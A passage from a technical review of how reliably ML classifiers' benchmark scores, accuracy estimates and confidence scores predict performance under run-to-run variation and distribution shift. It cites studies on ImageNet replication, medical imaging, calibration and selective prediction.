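Differences between runs also make it harder to show that one method is better than another. Christodoulou and colleagues did not include them when they estimated how many medical imaging papers ran a serious risk of naming the wrong winner. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added them in a simulation. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between runs of methods A and B, the standard error of the gap between them becomes

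$$\sqrt{SE_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2},$$

where $SE_{\text{test}}$ is the part due to the limited number of test cases. They assumed one percentage point for each method, based on earlier studies. Even with unlimited test cases, the standard error is then 1.4 points, and a method that leads by one point has about a 24% chance of really being no better. In their simulations, a lead generally had to exceed three points to be convincing. With fewer than 300 test cases, even six points wasn't enough.

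These thresholds are probably too strict. The earlier studies measured the variation between runs on test sets of 16 to 188 cases, so much of that variation could be the kind of luck Jordan describes. For tasks with two labels, Jordan approximates the variance in accuracy as the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10% and 100 test cases, the accuracy of equally good networks would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The comparison is rough because most of the medical figures don't measure accuracy, but the simulation may be counting the same luck twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for large test sets.

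Researchers can reduce the problem by training several networks with each method and comparing the averages. This supports a claim about the method, but a hospital usually installs one network and still needs to test it.

### How many individual answers depend on the run

Networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 61% classified one test picture correctly, so whether a network got that picture right depended largely on the seed.

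A common measure is ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two of the similarly accurate models disagree. For a set *R* of such models and *n* test cases, it is

$$\text{ambiguity}(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \ne g(x_i) \text{ for some } f, g \in R\big].$$

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured ambiguity in groups of 100 networks, keeping only those whose accuracy was within a chosen margin of the best, at most three points. For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was about 86% and ambiguity reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity was typically below 20%.

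A case counts as ambiguous if even one network answers it differently, so an ambiguity of 50% doesn't mean that replacing one network with another would change half of the answers. Pairs of McCoy's 100 BERT networks disagreed on only 6.9% of the benchmark examples on average, but for 28% of the examples, some networks were right and others wrong.

The conflict ratio measures how evenly the models split on one case. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) define it for two labels as the share of models that give the less common answer, so it is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. They tested their approach on decision trees, which classify a case by a series of simple questions, using data on reoffending from the American court software mentioned earlier. Ambiguity was 48% among 500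 trees and 52% among all of the more than two million sufficiently accurate trees of a certain type. A small group of models can thus reveal most of the disputed cases, at least for simple models like these.

The seed is one of many arbitrary choices. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate, using different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. They compared networks that started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. The typical error size differed by less than 0.7% between optimizers, but the forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of a typical error. When they used such forecasts to choose shares, the amount of trading varied by up to 58%, although returns relative to risk were similar before trading costs.

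### Averaging, selecting and abstaining

The simplest remedy is to train several networks and average their scores or combine their votes. This makes the result less dependent on any one run. In a lymph node metastasis study that Sanchez and colleagues cite, averaging reduced the standard deviation of the AUROC between runs from 2.4 points to 0.5. Combining networks can also improve accuracy. One group of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks reached 91.2% accuracy when combined, compared with an average of 87.5% for the individual networks.

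Averaging the networks' predictions can't correct a mistake that most of them make. On sentences with subject and object swapped, McCoy's networks were right 19% of the time on average. This means at least half of the networks can have been right on at most 38% of these sentences, so a majority vote could not have scored higher than that. The best single network scored 66%. D'Amour and colleagues also note that averaging may do worse on a stress test than a carefully chosen network.

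Developers can instead choose the network that does best on a stress test. This works if the differences are large and the test covers the weakness that matters, but a good result on one test is a poor predictor of results on others. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with BERT, results on the sentence-structure test had correlations of −0.1 to 0.2 with results on other language stress tests. Developers also need fresh examples to check that the chosen network didn't do best by luck. Choosing among networks doesn't help if they all fail, as with passive sentences.

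Developers may be able to remove a cue they know they don't want. D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records, and found that the networks relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. Both partly reflect hospital routines, which can change. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, as we would expect if networks can reach the same accuracy using other cues.

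The remaining option is to withhold an answer when the networks disagree. Apicella and colleagues recommend treating such cases as uncertain, and Frohnapfel and colleagues would have a person review them. Based on McCoy's results, a system that answered only when all 100 networks agreed would leave at least 28% of the benchmark examples to a person. Up to 7.5% of the answers it gave would be wrong, compared with about 16% for a single network. With a less strict rule, the system would refer fewer cases to a person but make more errors.

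Models' agreement can also be misleading because they learned from the same data. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the cases had random labels, so no model could predict them. Decision trees trained on one shared sample still largely agreed about these cases. When each tree learned from a different random selection of that sample, 200 trees were enough to reveal most of the disagreement. But such selections can't include a type of case missing from the original sample, and all the models may make the same mistake on it.

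## Can accuracy on new data be predicted?

Networks with equal benchmark scores can disagree on many individual cases, but a developer may only want to predict a network's average accuracy on new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the easiest version of this problem by building a new ImageNet test set that resembled the old one as closely as they could.

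Like ImageNet's makers, the researchers took photographs from Flickr, using similar searches and photographs from about the same years. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers then drew ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old test set.

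Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, which wiped out roughly five years of progress. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain about one point at most. Yet the ranking of the networks hardly changed (AlexNet came 64th on both test sets), and a simple formula predicted the new scores well:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%.$$

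### Why the scores fell

Later networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than earlier ones did, as the slope of 1.11 implies. Developers had compared networks on the same ImageNet test images for years and might have favoured those that happened to suit the images. If so, the later networks should have lost the most, because they had been through more rounds of comparison. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, though they couldn't rule out that reusing the test set had added about the same amount to every network's drop.

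Small differences in how people choose photographs can matter this much. The researchers built two more test sets of correctly labeled photographs from the same pool.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

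Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to the matching itself. They compare it to matching a pile of two-headed coins with coins from a fair pile. Someone flips every fair coin ten times and keeps those that land on heads each time. The kept coins now have the same record as the two-headed ones, but they will land on heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, some of the new photographs reached the required selection frequency because their ten workers happened to be generous. This had many chances to happen because the Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs.

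When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. This makes the networks look better, but their accuracy is still hard to predict, because even a careful team that tried to hold difficulty constant produced a mismatch that lowered accuracy by about eight points. Most people who use a network have much less control over their new data.

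### Wrong labels in the test set

The old score may also be inaccurate, because some of the test labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets. A program flagged examples whose label seemed unlikely given a network's confidence scores. Five workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. If fewer than three workers agreed with the label, it counted as an error.

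On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. For ImageNet it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images, though the workers agreed on a clear replacement label for only about half of these. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the examples that the program didn't flag.

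Correcting the labels left the ranking of networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 unchanged. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to give the original wrong label, and less likely to give the corrected one. Labelling mistakes follow patterns (people mistake tigers for cheetahs more often than for CD players), so a network with enough capacity can learn to repeat them. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that the small ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled ImageNet images rose by 6 percentage points. A company's own data may well have that many more labelling mistakes than a public benchmark, and a test with uncorrected labels would then favour the less accurate network.

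### Accuracy on the line

The orderly pattern that Recht and colleagues found turns up in many other places. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple statistical methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. In most cases, the points lay close to a line of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}) + v,$$

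where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. It explained 98.4% on satellite images, where the classifiers were trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Training a classifier for longer, or on more of the same data, only moved it along the line.

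Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose that every image has a difficulty τ, that every classifier has a skill *s*, and that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

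On the stretched scale, accuracy on any test set then rises in a straight line with skill, so accuracies on two test sets also form a straight line when plotted against each other. For example, if σ is 1 in both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old images would get 90% on the new ones, and one with 75% would get 63%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, as on the rebuilt ImageNet, even with no difference in how the two were tuned.

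This is the best evidence that benchmark scores help predict accuracy on other data. A developer choosing between two networks with clearly different scores should usually take the higher-scoring one, even if the new data are somewhat different. But predicting how accurate that network will be also requires the line's slope and height, which depend on the new data. Finding them this way takes labelled examples from the new setting.

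The fit is also tightest over a wide range of scores and is less informative about networks with nearly equal scores. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the network that had ranked fourth on the original test set came first.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, most clearly in Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Networks that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals they had learned from were anywhere from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate at a new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each type of network over ten training runs, so the random start can't explain all of it. The researchers think differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue account for much of the shift between hospitals.

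Results on chest X-rays can be even worse. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four public collections and tested them on all four. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over six labels, for networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital.

| Network | New X-rays from MIMIC-CXR | X-rays from ChestX-ray14 |
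|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.893 | 0.475 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.879 | 0.478 |
| ResNeXt101 | 0.875 | 0.487 |
| ResNet50 | 0.873 | 0.505 |
| ResNet101 | 0.872 | 0.499 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.853 | 0.708 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.760 | 0.741 |

The ranking is almost exactly reversed. A hospital that picked the network with the best score in Boston would have got the worst of the seven, with an AUROC slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Something similar happened to networks trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and tested on MIMIC-CXR. But of the networks trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, the one that did best on PadChest also did best on CheXpert.

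Each network was trained only once on each collection, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Some of the drop between collections may also come from the labels. Programs extracted most of them from radiologists' reports, and two radiologists who reviewed a sample from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert often disagreed with those labels.

Thresholds carried over even less well than rankings. With thresholds chosen on ChestX-ray14, ResNet50 had a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.76 there. On MIMIC-CXR, the same thresholds gave 0.999 and 0.001, so the network flagged nearly every finding in nearly every patient. This was hard to tell from its AUROC of 0.66.

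A line can also hold for a new dataset as a whole but fail for part of it. On new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, Kumar's ordinary Waterbirds network would be more accurate on average than the rebalanced one, even though its accuracy on its worst group is far lower. The average hides this reversal because the group on which the shortcut causes errors is small.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

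A hospital usually has plenty of its own X-rays before it has reliable labels for them. Several methods are designed to estimate a network's accuracy from such unlabelled data.

The simplest way to predict accuracy on new data is to average the network's confidence scores. If answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level, this average would equal the accuracy. On unfamiliar data, though, networks tend to be more confident than they should be.

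Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence in a way that doesn't require it to match accuracy. Suppose a network gets 8% of its old test images wrong. The method finds the threshold *t* that exactly 8% of those images fall below, and then counts how many of the new images fall below the same threshold. If 21% do, it estimates an accuracy of 79%. In symbols, where *s*(*x*) is the network's confidence on image *x*, it chooses *t* so that

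$$P_{\text{old}}\big(s(x) < t\big) = \text{error}_{\text{old}}, \quad \text{and estimates} \quad \text{error}_{\text{new}} \approx P_{\text{new}}\big(s(x) < t\big).$$

The images below the threshold needn't be the ones the network gets wrong. Only their number has to match.

A third approach, from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), compares the answers of several networks. Measuring how often two networks agree on new images requires no labels. When accuracies on old and new data form a line, the rates of agreement between pairs of networks usually do as well, with nearly the same slope and height. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy. If the fitted line had *u* = 0.9 and *v* = −0.3, a network with 95% accuracy on the old data should have about 88% on the new. The developer can also check whether the rates of agreement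 form a line at all, which gives partial warning of when the method may fail. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, and the match in slope and height seems to be specific to neural networks.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on 18 sets of shifted images in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. Estimates based on average confidence were off by a mean of 12.3 percentage points, and those based on the fitted threshold by about 8.5. A simpler agreement method, which treats the rate of disagreement between networks as the error rate, was off by 14.9 points.

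The averages hide large differences between datasets. The fitted threshold's accuracy predictions were off by about 2 points on new versions of ImageNet and by more than 19 on corrupted images from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

Li and colleagues propose combining the scores of the network under test with those of CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, and estimating accuracy from how well the tested network matches the combination. The estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, only slightly better than the best existing method (6.7). When they replaced CLIP's outputs with random ones, the average error was still only 8.1 points, so the information from CLIP seems to account for a fairly small part of the method's success.

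### A test on 29 datasets

Most of these methods had worked well on artificially damaged images. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets with many kinds of shift, using 1,444 trained networks. They measured only how well each method ranked the networks by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and −1 if it is exactly backwards. They called a method effective on a dataset if it scored above 0.7.

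The table shows four of the better methods. "Stability" is how often the network's answer stays the same when the image is altered slightly, and "label mix" compares the network's answers on the new data with the mix of labels in the old data.

| New data | Fitted threshold | Agreement | Stability | Label mix | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
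| Corrupted ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Sick women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

The last three rows show groups for which a shortcut fails. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so networks label blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence will count these errors as correct.

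Part of the failure probably comes from the test's design, because each of these groups has only one correct label. A perfect network would answer "waterbird" for every picture of a waterbird on land. The label-mix method is based on the old data's mix, which is mostly landbirds, so it gives lower ratings to networks that do better. This could explain why its correlations are so strongly negative.

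It can't explain the other failures so easily. Yu and colleagues also tested five methods that don't depend on the mix of labels, including the other three in the table. On single categories from a dataset without a strong shortcut, these methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The shortcuts therefore seem to be why these methods fail, although the CelebA group has only 180 test images, too few to rank similar networks reliably.

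### Two worlds with the same inputs

Better methods can't remove the problem entirely. The accuracy of a classifier *f* on new data is

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\; P_{\text{new}}\big(y = f(x) \mid x\big).$$

Unlabelled data show how often each input turns up, but not how often the classifier's answer is right for that input.

Suppose a classifier reports a disease whenever an X-ray shows a certain shadow. At the old hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients are sick. The shadow appears in 160 of the sick patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so the classifier is right about 160 sick patients and 720 healthy ones, or 88% of the total. At a new hospital, the shadow appears in 450 of 1,000 X-rays, compared with 240 at the old one. This difference could have at least three causes.

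| What changed | Patients with a shadow | Patients who are sick | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common but causes shadows as often as before | 450 | 500 | 85% |
| More patients have shadows, and a shadow means what it did before | 450 | 329 | 82% |
| The patients are like the old ones, but a scanner fault adds shadows at random | 450 | 200 | 69% |

The unlabelled X-rays look the same in all three cases, and so do the classifier's answers. Any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate in each case, so it will be wrong in at least two.

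Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together determine the correct labels. No method can work for every kind of shift, and they point out that this includes their own.

Among patients with a shadow, 89% would be sick in the first case, 67% in the second and 38% in the third, so checking whether 50 of them are sick would usually be enough to tell which case it was. Even a million unlabelled images wouldn't be enough without those labels.

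Some methods aim to set an upper limit on the network's error instead of giving a best guess. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, warn that earlier methods often overestimate accuracy when new data differ greatly from old data. They build on a method that trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The network's error on new data should then be no higher than its error on old data plus the increase in disagreement, with an allowance for limited samples. Mishra and Liu lower this limit by not rewarding the critic for disagreeing about new inputs that resemble old ones.

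This approach has two explicit assumptions. The same rule must link inputs to labels in both the original and new data, and the critic's extra disagreement must be at least as large as that of the true labels. The scanner fault breaks the first assumption, because a shadow no longer indicates the same label as before.

### A changed population or faulty data

Faults of this kind are common, since data pass through many programs before they reach a classifier. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One month, the recorded activity of many users drops. They may be losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or a program may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case they are no more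 likely to leave than before.

The researchers simulated both events, and a mixture of the two, for a classifier built from decision trees. They compared two standard ways of estimating its performance. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed, and gives more weight to old users who resemble the new ones. Transport assumes that only the recorded values have changed, so it pairs new records with old ones and carries over the old outcomes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are right.

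| What happened | Assume no change in performance | Reweighting | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false or only partly true, the developer would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

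Leest and colleagues suggest having the data pipeline record its own faults, such as which users it failed to match. Developers can then introduce the same faults into old, labelled data, reweight those data to reflect changes in the population, and measure the classifier's performance directly. In experiments with simulated faults, treating faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates and let the researchers estimate how much performance a repair would restore. But the method can reproduce only the faults that the pipeline records, so developers may mistake an unrecorded fault for a change in the population.

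## Do a network's confidence scores warn of its errors?

An accuracy estimate for a whole hospital can't show whether a network is right about one patient, but the network also gives each answer a confidence score. On data like its training data, wrong answers usually get lower scores than right ones, so a low score is a useful warning. But some wrong answers get high scores, and these become more common when the data change.

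### From outputs to confidence scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each label, called a logit, which can be any size. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into scores between 0 and 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 4, 2 and 1, the scores are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The formula only ensures that the scores add up to 100%, which makes them look like probabilities. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The network has only two labels, so it has to divide all of its confidence between "cat" and "dog".

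Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Testers usually measure this by sorting answers into bins by confidence. For *n* answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

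| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 700 | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 2.1 |

The ECE is 4.6 percentage points. A low ECE can hide differences within a bin. If a network assigns a confidence of 80% to equal numbers of men and women, and is right about 95% of the men and 65% of the women, the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

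### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) drew attention to the problem in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much smaller design from the 1990s. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

Part of the reason is the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. Raising that score from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on an image from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right. A large network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly can therefore keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, Guo and colleagues saw the test error fall from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test images rose. Over that period,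 the network's scores became worse estimates of its chance of being right.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number *T* before applying the softmax. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of labelled images. With *T* = 2, the scores in the cat example become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. "Cat" still comes first, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

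Some later designs are less overconfident on familiar data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the newest image networks of the time were among the best calibrated, particularly those that don't use convolutions. Some networks are underconfident. Temperature scaling can correct either fault if the developers have labelled data from the setting where the network will be used.

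### Calibrated scores that can't pick out errors

Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 95%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong. Suppose another classifier gives all its right answers a confidence of 60% and all its wrong ones 55%. Its scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error.

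Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first classifier's AUROC is 0.5 and the second's is 1.

Temperature scaling does little to help confidence scores distinguish errors from correct answers. With two labels, it can't change which of two answers has the higher confidence. With more labels, it can reorder some answers, but it still uses only the logits. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine kinds of confidence score on six medical datasets and found that better calibration did not necessarily make errors easier to detect. None of the more advanced scores consistently did better than the plain softmax score.

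### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can use confidence scores to answer only when it is confident and pass the remaining cases to a person. This is called selective prediction. If $s_i$ is the confidence in answer *i*, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a threshold τ gives

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}.$$

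Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, usually lowers the error rate too. Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, which a hospital can use to find how many cases its doctors would have to review to reach a given error rate.

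In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) gives an example with a ResNet-18 that was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its confidence measure was entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the softmax spreads its scores over several labels. The system answered 84.8% of the 10,000 test images, with an error rate of 2.05% on those images. A person reviewing the other 1,518 images, about 15% of the total, would see about 534 of the network's 708 errors, or three quarters, but about 174 errors would go unreviewed.

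Gogulapati chose the threshold using 1,000 other labelled images, so that a cautious upper limit on the error stayed below 5%. He adjusted the limit to account for the 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size he considered. If new images come from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that all 315 limits hold. The experiment used only one network, trained once, and included no shifted data.

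### Abstaining can widen gaps between groups

A system that abstains when its confidence is low can make fewer errors overall without making fewer for every group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found on five image and text datasets that abstaining often widened existing gaps in accuracy. For some groups, accuracy fell as the system abstained more often.

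A small calculation makes this less surprising. An answer's margin is the network's confidence in it, with a positive sign if the answer is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the system abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1.

| | Average margin | Accuracy without abstaining | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers |
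|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Group B | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In group B, correct answers tend to have low confidence, so abstaining when confidence is low discards them faster than it discards errors. A shortcut can cause this. A network that relies on the background may label a waterbird on land "landbird" with high confidence, and be less confident when it also detects the bird's shape.

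Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad class of symmetric distributions, including this one, abstaining raises accuracy in groups where the network is right more than half the time and lowers it in the others. They also trained networks with group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group is doing worst, to make accuracy more equal across groups before any abstaining. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. So abstaining seems safest for groups on which the network already does fairly well, and a tester should draw a separate risk–coverage curve for each group.

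### High confidence far from the training data

One might hope that a network would be unsure about anything very different from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that for ReLU networks, the opposite is usually true, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*. Such a network is linear in pieces, and there are only finitely many pieces. If someone multiplies an input *x* by a larger and larger number α, the result eventually stays within one piece, where each logit has the form

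$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha a_k + b_k.$$

As α increases, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%, unless two labels tie for the largest slope $a_k$. If the gap between two labels grows by 0.5 per unit of α, the confidence is 99.3% after ten units (a gap of 5) and 99.995% after twenty (a gap of 10). Temperature scaling only delays this, because the gap still grows without limit when the logits are divided by a fixed *T*.

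Pixel values have a maximum, so no real photograph lies infinitely far away, and the theorem doesn't give the confidence for any particular unfamiliar picture. But it does show that we can't rely on softmax confidence to fall just because an input is extreme. The researchers also proposed training networks to have low confidence on noise images, which helped with many unfamiliar inputs.

### Confidence under distribution shift

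Less extreme changes also make scores unreliable. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods on increasingly shifted data and found that calibration generally got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling fitted to the original data did not prevent this. Averaging the scores of several separately trained networks worked better, though calibration still got worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also found, in later networks, that calibration error after temperature scaling rose under shift for every network tested.

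Confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors more reliably under some kinds of shift than others. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 ways of detecting errors on five ImageNet networks. The table shows the AUROC of the ordinary softmax score for three of the networks. ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers, a newer design than ResNet-50.

| Images | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
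|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted (average of 75 tests) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

ViT-B/16 was 84.5% accurate on ordinary images, but when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher confidence about one time in eight. On ImageNet-A, this happened about one time in three. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a version of ResNet-50 misclassified them, which partly explains why that network's confidence scores were nearly useless as a warning of errors on this dataset.

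Even if a network's AUROC stays the same, the answers that pass a confidence threshold can become less reliable. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the network gets 10% of all cases wrong, 3.6% of the accepted answers will be errors. If a shift in the data raises its error rate to 50% and the threshold still accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers, 25% of the accepted answers will be errors.

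More elaborate scores have brought little improvement. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many methods across several kinds of failure and found that a simple softmax score did best overall. Shin and Kim's method, which combines the softmax score with a measure of how unusual an image is for its predicted class, was almost never worse than the softmax score alone. But it raised the average AUROC under shift by less than 0.01 in their main comparison of three networks. A well-known method based only on distance from the training data did worse than guessing with ViT-B/16, with an average AUROC of 0.42.

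Another way to detect errors is to alter an image slightly and check whether the network's answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this check in 201 evaluations. On clean data, it was worse than the softmax score at detecting errors for every type of network, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computing. It was more useful against adversarial attacks, which often raise confidence in the wrong answer. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the check distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the softmax score. Attackers who knew about the check could evade it, but they then succeeded much less often in changing the network's answer.

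### Conformal prediction

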